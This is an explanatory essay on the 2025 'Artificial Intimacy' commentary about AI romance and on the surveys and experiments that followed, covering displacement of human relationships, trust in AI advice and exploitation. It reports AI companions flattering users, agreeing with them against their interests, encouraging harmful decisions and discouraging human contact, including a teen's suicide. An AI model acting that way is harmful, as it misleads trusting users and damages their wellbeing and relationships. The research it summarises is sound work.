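# "Artificial intimacy": Daniel Shank, Mayu Koike and Steve Loughnan on the ethical risks of AI romance

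## What does the paper say, and how did it reach the public?

An AI romance is a relationship in which a person treats an artificial intelligence (AI) as a romantic partner, whether or not the AI can feel anything in return. The partner may be a chatbot on a phone, a video game character, a hologram or a robot. Some people choose an AI companion, which is a chatbot or character designed for friendship or romance. Others grow attached to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which they may have first used for practical tasks.

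In April 2025 three psychologists set out the ethical problems they saw in such relationships. Shank, Koike and Loughnan (2025), in *Artificial Intimacy*, took three pages to do it: pages 499 to 501 of volume 29, issue 6, of the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The piece went online on 11 April and came out in the June issue. It is an opinion article with no new data. The authors name three dangers and ask other psychologists to study them. (What follows draws on the abstract, the publisher's press release and Shank's own interviews and later statements, not on the journal's full text.)

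According to the abstract, AI partners pose three dangers. They can be "invasive suitors" that disrupt relationships between humans, "malicious advisers" that give harmful advice to people who have come to trust them, and "tools of exploitation" that companies or criminals use to get something from the user.

Lead author Daniel Shank, who teaches at the Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T), came to the subject from research on how people judge machines. He has a master's degree in AI and a doctorate in sociology. His staff profile, Missouri S&T's *Daniel B. Shank*, lists projects on how people judge the morality and mind of an AI compared with those of a human. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for the degree to which a person sees another being as able to think, plan and feel. Mayu Koike and Steve Loughnan have studied romance with virtual characters and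 anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to nonhuman things. In keeping with this background, the paper is mostly about the human partner.

### The step on which the argument rests

Shank, Koike and Loughnan use the term relational AI for an AI system with which a person keeps up a continuing personal relationship, as opposed to one-off use. Their key claim is that human love does not require AIs that can love, "only that we subjectively treat them as romantic partners". The quotation appears in Hello Future, the online magazine of the French telecoms company Orange, which interviewed Shank.

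The reasoning is roughly that falling in love, trusting a partner, confiding in them and dreading their loss all happen inside a person and depend on how that person sees the partner. Someone who sees a chatbot as a partner can therefore come to respond to it in the same ways. The chatbot can then gain influence from the same things that give human lovers influence over each other, such as knowing each other's secrets or being available to talk at two in the morning. People can worry about this without first settling whether machines are conscious.

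In the same article, Moustafa Zouinar, a researcher at Orange Labs, supported the premise with the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Although ELIZA was crude by later standards, some users became emotionally dependent on it. Today's systems offer much more. Shank described to Orange a partner whose body and personality the user can choose and change, "who is always available but not insistent, who does not judge or abandon".

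The premise that a person can love a chatbot is modest and probably sound. But each of the three dangers still needs its own evidence, because this love may not work like human love in every way. Someone might adore an AI companion and still check its medical advice with a doctor, or might enjoy its company most evenings without wanting to see friends any less.

A later paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, by physicians at Harvard and Baylor, defines relational AI differently. It uses the term for chatbots designed to "simulate emotional support, companionship, or intimacy", as quoted by Futurism. Shank and colleagues define the term by the relationship rather than the product's design, so they include an ordinary assistant once somebody starts treating it as a boyfriend. The choice of definition affects estimates of how many people are involved.

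### Two weddings

Journalists writing about AI romance like to mention people who have married their machines. Two cases come up again and again.

In November 2018, Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese school administrator, held a wedding ceremony with Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer with a computer-generated voice. WTVR's *Beyond dimensions* (2018), drawing on a CNN interview, called her a hologram and noted that the law does not recognise the marriage. The Japan Times (2022) described a small, unofficial ceremony in Tokyo, with Miku in the form of a plush doll dressed in white. Kondo had by then been attached to her for about a decade and credited her with pulling him out of a deep depression. Ryall (2023), in *Japan*, a report for Deutsche Welle, wrote that he was now campaigning for equal rights for "fictosexuals", people whose partners are fictional characters.

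Alicia Framis, a Spanish artist, married a hologram in the Netherlands. Euronews (2024) reported in January 2024 that she had built the hologram, AILex, from profiles of her past relationships, was designing her own dress, and planned to hold the ceremony that summer on the roof of a museum depot in Rotterdam. The wedding was delayed until autumn and took place on 9 November 2024, according to Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *Love 2.0* (2025). In *The Hybrid Couple*, her gallery, Upstream Gallery, says anyone with a museum ticket could attend and describes the marriage as both an artistic performance and "a serious exploration" of AI's place in emotional life.

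Both weddings happened, but neither is what most readers would imagine when they hear that people are marrying AIs. Framis may have felt something, but she was making art, so her case is a poor guide to what ordinary users do. Kondo was clearly sincere, but Miku in 2018 was a singing character, four years before ChatGPT existed, and at the altar she was a doll. His story is strong evidence for the paper's premise, since few partners could be less able to love someone back, but it is very weak evidence about AI.

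A newer case fits better. In late 2025, a Japanese woman, Yurina Noguchi, symbolically married Klaus, an AI persona (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Japan does not recognise that marriage either.

### How many people

Weddings are rare by any measure. For the wider phenomenon there is a recent American survey, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026 and asked those who used AI language models whether they had turned to them, in the past six months, for any of seven purposes:

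- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters
- company when lonely
- discussing feelings
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

Anyone who ticked at least one counted as an "AI companion user". That came to 27% of adult internet users.

The headline figure of 27% is much too high as a measure of AI romance, because it includes anyone who once asked a chatbot for a limerick. Of these companion users, 9% had used AI for romantic chat, which is about 2.4% of internet-using adults, or one in forty. That includes people who tried it out of curiosity, so the share with a continuing AI romance is presumably lower. Friendship is more common, with 31% of companion users considering their chatbot a friend and another 15% choosing "it's more complicated than that".

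In the past six months, 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. Some of that gap comes from the survey's design, because the pollsters started with people who use general-purpose models and may have missed those who use only a companion app. Still, a definition of relational AI that covered only purpose-built companions would leave out many of the relationships people report.

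The survey also provides a rough first measure of all three dangers among companion users in general. The center published no separate answers for romantic users, who would make up only about ninety of the 1,000 companion users in the sample.

| Danger | What companion users told the Elon pollsters |
|---|---|
| Invasive suitors | 59% would rather talk with friends and family, 11% with AI, and 27% value both about equally; 6% said their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people |
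| Malicious advisers | 71% said AI gives them good advice; 46% have "complete" or "a lot of" trust in its information and advice; 35% said it at times agrees with them too much |
| Tools of exploitation | 39% have told AI things they would not tell other people; 31% have "complete" or "a lot of" trust that their chats are private |

These figures suggest that users find AI partners less invasive than the label "invasive suitors" implies. The figures on advice and secrets are more worrying, because a bad adviser or an exploiter would need trust and disclosure, and a large minority of users already provide both. All the figures are self-reported, though, and people who are drifting away from their friends may be slow to notice it.

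Shank, Koike and Loughnan ended their abstract by asking for "new psychological research on why and how humans love machines". Some of it is under way. University of Missouri–St. Louis (2026) announced in March that Sandra Langeslag, a psychologist, and Necdet Gürkan, an information systems researcher, were starting a joint study of people who fall in love with AI. The announcement also shows how badly the field needs good numbers. In it, the university states, without giving a source, that a third of adults have had a romantic relationship with AI. That is more than ten times what the Elon survey implies. A question about a whole lifetime will catch more people than one about six months, but hardly that many more. The university adds that nearly one in five high schoolers say that they "or someone they know" has had such a relationship, but many of those students could be thinking of the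 same classmate.

### The press release and the coverage

Most people who heard of the article learned of it through a press release from its publisher, Cell Press. The release opened with extreme cases, including people who had married AI companions in ceremonies that weren't legally binding and people who had killed themselves after receiving advice from a chatbot. Further down, Shank said that AI was disrupting human relationships in individual cases, but that it was "unclear" whether this would become widespread.

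The release appears to be accurate, but a reader who stops after the opening learns about deaths and weddings and misses the later admission that nobody knows how common any of this is. That admission is arguably the most important sentence in the release, because it explains why the authors were asking for research.

The commentary received wide coverage for a three-page paper. By 3 June 2025, more than a dozen online outlets had cited it and Shank had given five interviews, according to Missouri S&T's *Shank explores the ethics of AI romance in widely cited commentary* (2025). Several science-news sites reprinted the release without checking its claims, and the university's count does not separate these reprints from other coverage, so the interviews are the better measure of independent interest. Shank's CV lists interviews with Slate, Mashable, the Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo*, the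 Spanish magazine *Mujer Hoy* and Orange's Hello Future.

The Orange piece added original reporting, including comments from a second researcher, Zouinar, on the risk of bad advice. Zouinar said that because these systems work on probabilities, it is impossible in principle to guarantee that they will never produce something harmful. Shank suggested borrowing from the tools that clinicians use to spot addiction, suicidal thoughts and abusive relationships, and using counselling techniques to help people recognise and leave a manipulative AI partner. He also wanted designers and lawmakers to share responsibility, through audits and warnings.

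Even here, the coverage went further than the researchers did. Orange's writer, not Shank, declared that the psychology of AI love "warrants an urgent public health alert". The piece also opens with Framis's marriage without saying that it was a performance. The writer of the blog Ethical Psychology also went further, on a smaller scale, when posting the abstract with a summary in May 2025. The summary presents the article as "a call to action for psychologists to lead" in guiding the moral future of human–AI relationships, whereas Shank and colleagues ask for studies in the abstract.

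### What Shank said next

Shank's tone also sharpened in *The Harm of AI Romance*, a TEDx talk he gave at Missouri S&T in 2025. He began with the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy who had spent ten months in an increasingly romantic exchange with a Character.AI companion. He then described four characteristics of the machines, each with a memorable name, instead of the article's three dangers.

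Shank described AI companions as "automatons". Their makers train them on masses of human communication, so they sound human, and Character.AI's also have backstories, photos and voices. They are "doppelgangers" that mirror the user's interests and return to old topics. They are also "sycophants"; sycophancy is the standard term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. Shank observed that encouragement is usually a good thing, but these systems encourage harmful decisions as well as healthy ones. Finally, he called them "psychotics" because they make up their own realities. An invented world, such as an afterlife in which the boy and his companion would be together, is much harder to check than an invented fact, which a user can compare with a source.

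In Shank's account, the same four characteristics produce both the romance and the harm. The harm is therefore hard to engineer away, because the characteristics that make a companion dangerous are also the ones people like. But the talk supports this idea with only one case, and every user encounters these characteristics. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after using AI, and 16% said they feel worse. The four characteristics can't explain why some users are harmed and others aren't, so some other factor must matter, perhaps age, illness, isolation or the particular product.

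Shank's remedies were better guardrails, better understanding and better choices. He said guardrails would need public demand, company incentives and government regulation together, and should protect children first. He was relaxed about choices, comparing AI companions to video games and social media, which are enjoyable but which some people take too far. His call for better understanding fits a little awkwardly with the article. He warned that without it people might suppose that AI companions have real motivations and beliefs. He said they have none, so "malicious" in "malicious advisers" can only describe the advice. But on the article's premise, love does not depend on what the machine really is. One respondent told the Elon pollsters that AI has no concern for its users but is skilled at giving them the impression of being cared for, so this person understood the machine and still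 had the feeling.

In 2026 Shank wrote an article for doctors in *Missouri Medicine* on the risks and benefits of AI companions for patients. Then in July he appeared on the podcast Notes & Things. According to Missouri S&T's *Shank discusses AI companions, loneliness on podcast* (2026), the episode was titled "AI Companions Are Junk Food for Loneliness" and had a subtitle about fast relationships that leave people emptier than before.

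His central point hardly changed: these attachments are real to the people who have them and can hurt them. But he became more confident about the scale of the harm. In the press release he had said it was unclear whether disruption would spread. In the talk he said that the harm "is expanding" and that there were "many, many more" stories like Setzer's, though he gave no count. The title of his medical article included benefits, which the three labels of 2025 had not. By the time of the podcast, the topic had widened from romance to loneliness.

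The junk-food comparison, whether it came from Shank or the host, implies a claim about ordinary users that is not in the 2025 abstract. In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users said they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, and only 7% said their bot at times makes them feel lonely. These results don't rule out the comparison, because junk food is also enjoyable at the time. Testing the claim would mean following the same people for months.

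## Do AI partners damage human relationships?

The "invasive suitor" argument starts from the AI partner Shank described to Orange, which users can customise and which never judges or leaves them. Citing earlier research, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that users don't have to care for it in return, so they avoid the fear of rejection and much of the effort of a human relationship. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* summarises research in which some Replika users experience its love as unconditional in a way that human partners rarely sustain.

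Somebody who gets used to such treatment may start to expect it from people, who get tired, have bad days and want to talk about their own problems. According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, they may then become disappointed with people and less motivated to seek them out. A single person might stop dating, and a person in a couple might withdraw or pick fights.

Each step is plausible, but none necessarily follows from the one before. Many people enjoy romantic novels without resenting their spouses for falling short of the hero. The starting point is also questionable, because AI partners do, in a sense, leave. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and Pang and colleagues report that users described grief comparable to that of losing a human partner. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reported on a newer study in which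 some users grieved after a personality update.

An unreliable AI partner might compete less with a human one, although a user's attachment can survive a breakup. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI. Seven had broken up with their companion, and five of those seven had gone back.

The label "invasive suitor" covers three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is displacement, meaning that people move time, interest or effort from human relationships to an AI. To detect it, researchers have to track people's social lives for months. The second is that an AI partner changes what people expect of human partners, which may matter only when they next meet a possible partner. The third is that an AI partner harms an existing couple. In that case the other person's account also matters, and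 researchers could ask for it.

### Time with other people

Hardly any researchers have directly measured whether AI partners displace human relationships. They mostly ask about loneliness instead, which is a rough proxy because a person can see friends as often as before and still feel lonelier.

In a study published in *Psychological Science*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). The study had more than 2,000 participants, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a research summary on an app maker's website. Lonelier people turned to chatbots more, and heavier use of social chatbots also predicted more loneliness.

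Following people over time helps establish the order of events, because loneliness in June can't have caused chatbot use in January, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Someone who has just moved to a new city may talk to a chatbot in the first weeks and feel lonely for the rest of the year, both because of the move. According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. All their data came from self-reports.

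In short experiments, Moen writes, people who chatted briefly with a companion bot felt less lonely afterwards, by about as much as people who had talked to a human. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerns effects over a year rather than an hour. But displacement happens over months, and few good experiments last that long. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 36 studies of dependence on AI, more than half of them correlational, and describes one experiment. In that experiment, the researchers' manipulation had no significant effect, while people who used chatbots of their own accord had a higher risk of problematic use. Because researchers can't assign people to fall in love with a bot, a null result among assigned users may be weak evidence about people who choose to use one.

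Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, which maps 58 sources. They found the strongest evidence for therapeutic chatbots, which relieve symptoms in the short term in some settings. They called the evidence on long-term loneliness and displacement "thin", and listed displacement among risks that are "reported and hypothesized".

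A study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. Zhang called AI companionship a social snack, if not junk food, which is close to the title of Shank's podcast episode. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Social Junk Food* (2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion, that confiding in a machine lowers wellbeing. That may be true, but unhappy people also have more to confide, which alone could produce the same pattern.

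In the largest recent survey, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

Those two numbers limit how much friendship AI can have replaced outright. Even if every respondent without a strong friendship were also a companion user, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong friend, though they might see that friend less often than before. Young people who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, the AI use affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Young people with no friendships of any kind stood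 out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family. Companionship is also a much broader category than romance, so a small group of isolated users in love with an AI could easily go unnoticed in these averages.

### What people come to expect

Surveys are of little use for learning how expectations change, and Andree Hartanto of Singapore Management University and co-authors found few relevant studies in their systematic review of romantic AI companionship. Chen and Hiniker's interview study is therefore worth a close look, even though it is small.

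The researchers interviewed each participant for about an hour in the spring and summer of 2026, and most participants also shared chat records. All had begun an AI romance between the ages of 18 and 25. Most thought it had been good for them overall. They described comfort before exams, company after family rows, and relief at not having to burden their friends. Several said they had learned to talk about their feelings before exploding.

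Some had also lost interest in people. One woman said that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, though she didn't think it was a big problem. Another said she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, because she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI. A man who had created his own companion wanted a human partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. Another considered people imperfect compared with the chatbot Grok, which he treated as the perfect model.

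An AI companion can sometimes both harm and help the same person's human relationships. One participant, now 21, spent a summer texting her Replika companion every night. She gave up video games and stopped joining calls with her friends, which is displacement. Then she started college, and she credits the companion's pep talks with giving her the confidence to make many good friends. A researcher who surveyed her in July would have recorded the harm but missed the benefit that was apparent by October.

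Higher expectations can also benefit people. After dating a bot that listened, one woman noticed that her ex-boyfriend never had. A man whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone else was at first confused when his AI companion encouraged him to get on with his life. If people like these turn down bad partners, they may spend more time single and be better off. So a fall in dating wouldn't by itself prove damage. Researchers would also need to know whom people were turning down and why.

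None of this shows how common each outcome is. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities about AI companions and by contacting people who had gone public about their relationships, and ten of the sixteen participants were still in one. People who had tried an AI romance and found it dull would be unlikely to be in the sample.

Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community devoted to AI romance and concluded that the AI amplifies a user's existing emotional state, so it helps people who are already recovering and speeds the decline of people who are getting worse. This would partly explain why the same product helps some users and harms others. It would also mean that a study could find an average effect near zero even if many users' lives changed a lot. But interviews are a weak test of the idea, because people who know how things turned out may remember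 their starting point differently. A better test would measure people's state of mind before they first used the app.

### Couples who already exist

The main evidence on couples is *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34% had tried it. Frequent use was more common among married people (17%) than among those dating (13%).

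That 15% is far above the one in forty in the Elon survey, though Elon's respondents were adults of all ages. "Often" was the top of a four-point scale, and the researchers guess that it means at least once a month. The sample came from online panels, with quotas for sex, region and race. About 15% of respondents identified as completely or mostly homosexual, which looks high, so the sample may not resemble young American couples in general.

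Secrecy was common. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about their AI use, and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware of it. Of the frequent users who were hiding something, 69% thought it important that their partner not learn the full extent, and 52% expected disapproval. Yet most users didn't seem to think they were cheating on anyone. Among people in relationships who used AI companions, 68% thought doing so enhanced their human relationships, although 54% also said they used AI to replace particular ones. At least half of frequent users wished their partner behaved more like their AI (the body of the report gives 60% and the executive summary 50%, without explanation).

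The authors estimated how likely the heaviest users were to report a high-quality relationship, compared with everybody else, after adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance. The heaviest users, who often did both romantic chat and roleplay, were 9% of the sample, or roughly 220 people.

| Estimated chance of reporting | Everyone else | Heaviest AI users | Change in odds |
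|---|---|---|---|
| High stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | 46% lower |
| High-quality communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | 40% lower |
| High satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | 36% higher |

The last column shows the drop in odds, which are the chance that something is the case divided by the chance that it isn't. For stability, the odds are 42.4 to 57.6, or about 0.74, for everyone else and 28.2 to 71.8, or about 0.39, for the heaviest users. That is a drop of nearly half, which is where the 46% comes from. Willoughby and colleagues write that heavy use lowered the "likelihood" of a stable relationship by 46%, but most readers will take that to mean the probability, which fell by 14 percentage points, or about a third. The difference is larger for communication, where the odds fell by 40% but the probability fell by only 8.5 points, or about a tenth.

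The satisfaction result conflicts with the others. Heavy users were more likely to be highly satisfied with their human relationship, but when the questions were analyzed separately, this held only for physical intimacy. Heavy users also reported more sex with their partners. The authors suggest that AI gives people a "fragile satisfaction" by letting them avoid difficult conversations. That may be right, but the survey didn't test it. The executive summary and the Wheatley Institute's web page about the report both omit the satisfaction finding.

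The institute, at Brigham Young University, published the report jointly with the Institute for Family Studies. Both exist partly to strengthen marriage and family life, and the authors call AI romance "counterfeit" in their introduction. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the full report includes the figure that doesn't fit their view, but it is a reason to rely on the numbers rather than the headings, such as the claim that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships".

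The survey can't support that heading because it is cross-sectional, meaning that it asked everyone only once. Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants show why this matters. One turned to an AI companion when her boyfriend was already thinking of breaking up with her. The other is the woman whose AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, so the AI may have caused the trouble in her relationship. Both women could give the same answers in a survey like *Secret Soulmates*, as AI users in shaky relationships. Something else, such as depression, could also both push people towards AI and strain their relationships. *Secret Soulmates* didn't adjust for this, and it acknowledges that the direction of causation is unclear.

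To get better evidence, researchers would have to question both partners, ideally before either started a relationship with an AI, and then again over a year or two. That would also help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the lying. A partner who discovers months of hidden sexual chat may be hurt as much by the secrecy as by the chat. A third of the people in the survey regarded AI companion use as a form of cheating.

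One experiment, cited by Chen and Hiniker, does provide evidence about cause, though it isn't about romance. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Someone who consults a flattering chatbot about a quarrel with their partner will probably also be less willing to make up. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

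### Attachment, addiction and the mind in the machine

Reviewers who examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots concluded that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They therefore question much of the worry about AI partners, which assumes that users are addicted or attached. The review, whose lead author is the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) covered it on 2 December in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*.

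"Attachment" and "problematic use" have strict meanings here. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. Merely liking a chatbot or relying on it to calm down does not meet either definition.

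The reviewers are right that the field uses its terms loosely. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, five of which used addiction frameworks to study what looked more like attachment. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 666 adults in China, counts displaced offline communication as part of problematic dependence. It also counts feeling understood by the AI, which is not in itself a symptom.

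Still, the reviewers' "falls short of showing" conclusion is based on 12 studies, a set they describe as non-exhaustive. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants reported things that sound a lot like attachment. One curled up on the floor before an exam and turned to her AI companion for comfort. Another couldn't stay broken up for more than a few days and compared it to taking drugs. The invasive suitor argument also doesn't depend on whether AI romance is an addiction, since a hobby like golf can strain a marriage without being one.

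Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard, distinguishes secure attachment to them, which can be beneficial, from a dysfunctional kind that may arise when the companion responds inconsistently. He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine personal, empathetic replies with instant access and little risk of rejection.

An AI might become a serious rival to a person if the user believes it has a mind. This is one reason mind perception matters to the research that Shank, Koike and Loughnan called for. A user might think a chatbot can plan and reason without thinking that it feels anything, and for a lover the feelings presumably matter more. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that people who saw an AI as sentient, warm or emotionally intelligent also tended to show more problematic use. Here too, causation could run either way, since people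 who are already in love with an AI may be inclined to see feelings in it.

Asking users whether their chatbot is conscious may not show whether they attribute a mind to it. Li and colleagues point out that people may do so implicitly even when they know the system is artificial. A more convincing study would randomly assign users to companions that appear to have more or less inner life, then track how much time the users spend with friends and partners.

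Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that such a study could find an effect. One participant ended her romance partly because her companion could discuss a film but had never experienced one. But doubt doesn't always end a romance for good. The woman who couldn't stay broken up had stopped talking to her companion because she wondered whether he really liked her or was just programmed to. Another participant's chatbot repeatedly told her to love someone in the real world, but she kept declaring her love for three or four days, until it said it would be with her.

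## Do people follow bad advice from an AI they trust?

In the press release, Shank explained how an AI partner could become a "malicious adviser". Someone talks to it for months about their work, family and fears, and comes to feel that it knows and cares about them. People tend to assume that whoever knows them best will give them the best advice. So if the AI suggests quitting a job or skipping medication, they may do it.

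Shank described two faults in his talk, fabrication and sycophancy, that could make an AI's advice bad. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, argues that users can fact-check a fabrication but not a sycophantic distortion. That's a little too strong, since a blunt friend can often spot the distortion, but someone who confides only in an AI won't get a friend's opinion.

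Neither fault requires any malice, although companies or criminals might also steer a companion's advice on purpose.

### Being known and feeling understood

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people grow closer to an AI that knows more about them. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about relationships. Some got a chatbot that started afresh each day, some got one with summaries of their earlier conversations, and some got one with a profile of them based on a long questionnaire.

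People noticed when the chatbot knew more about them, but they felt no closer to it. After the first session, they were less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing. The chatbots with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the different instructions the researchers gave them may explain some of this gap. Over the five days, closeness and willingness to take advice rose in all three groups.

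A longer trial supports this. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic or neutral AI felt more and more understood, even though the researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation.

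The sycophantic AI made people feel most understood, and they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for about 59% of the difference from the neutral group, although this kind of analysis can't prove that the feeling caused the difference.

Shank seems to be right that feeling understood matters, but an AI can produce that feeling without knowing a person well. Agreement and repetition may be enough. This makes the danger somewhat greater, because switching off a companion's memory wouldn't remove it.

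None of these studies lasted as long as a typical romance. A month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found that attachment to a relationship-seeking AI persisted even as people enjoyed talking to it less. People might therefore keep consulting a companion after the initial pleasure has worn off.

### From trust to action

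Many people act on a chatbot's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice.

In a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so discussing a personal problem added about 16 percentage points. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. This is some evidence that people follow advice more often when the chatbot knows about them, but the effect is small.

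More worryingly, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. However, the researchers found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and their filter stopped those from reaching anyone. The trial therefore shows that people are willing to follow an AI's advice, but not whether they would do so when the advice is bad.

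Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did test bad advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. Some got an AI adviser that always argued for the wrong answer.

When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they learned which AI to trust. A consistently right AI persuaded them 67% of the time, and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them more often (48%) than the consistently right one (38%). Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion.

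These questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two possible answers. People know more about their own lives than about physics puzzles, so they may resist bad personal advice better. But they often get no feedback on personal advice. For example, someone who leaves a spouse on a chatbot's advice never finds out how the marriage would have gone.

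Trusting an adviser more doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some got no advice. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations didn't differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

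This is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because the AI's advice gave people little to resist. When the AI suggested an amount, it averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. When the researchers asked the model directly what it would do, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it had adapted to the person it was advising.

### Flattery and warmth

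Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment that people were less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a sycophantic AI. *Science* published their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in 2026. The researchers first gave 11 AI models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

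Then 800 people talked to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more.

Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is a poor standard for human advice because it is an argumentative place. But the difference between AI and people looks real, because in their own experiment, where advisers and advisees came from the same pool, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human ones.

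The other problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that some of the effect in the quarrel experiment may have come from the comparison AI nudging people to apologise, rather than from the flattery. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, and found that a single conversation with the sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

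AI companions are usually warm as well as agreeable, and warmth may make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on real conversations whose replies had been rewritten to sound kinder without changing the content. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

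On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and about 11 when the user stated a false belief. Models trained to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself did not cause the extra errors. The warm models did nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

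Expressing closeness to the model didn't significantly widen the gap, and expressing admiration narrowed it to 5.2 points, which is mildly reassuring for AI romance. The risk was greatest for users who expressed sadness, though plenty of people are both sad and adoring. The study tested only the models' answers, not whether anyone would have believed them.

The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, not people who were there because they loved an AI. They talked to a system the researchers had chosen, for between a few minutes and a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed real companion users for longer. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, but it studied their well-being, not whether they took advice. So there is good evidence on advice for ordinary users, but almost no evidence for people in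 an AI romance.

### The machine penalty

Two months after the article went online, Shank's university announced his book *The Machine Penalty*, in which he seems to worry about the opposite problem. He argues that people value the same painting, evaluation or piece of advice less when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. According to Missouri S&T's *New psychology book examines how people compare AI versus humans* (2025), Shank thinks people readily accept machine advice on objective tasks such as chess, but often prefer a human for personal matters such as careers. They may lose out by ignoring a machine's good ideas.

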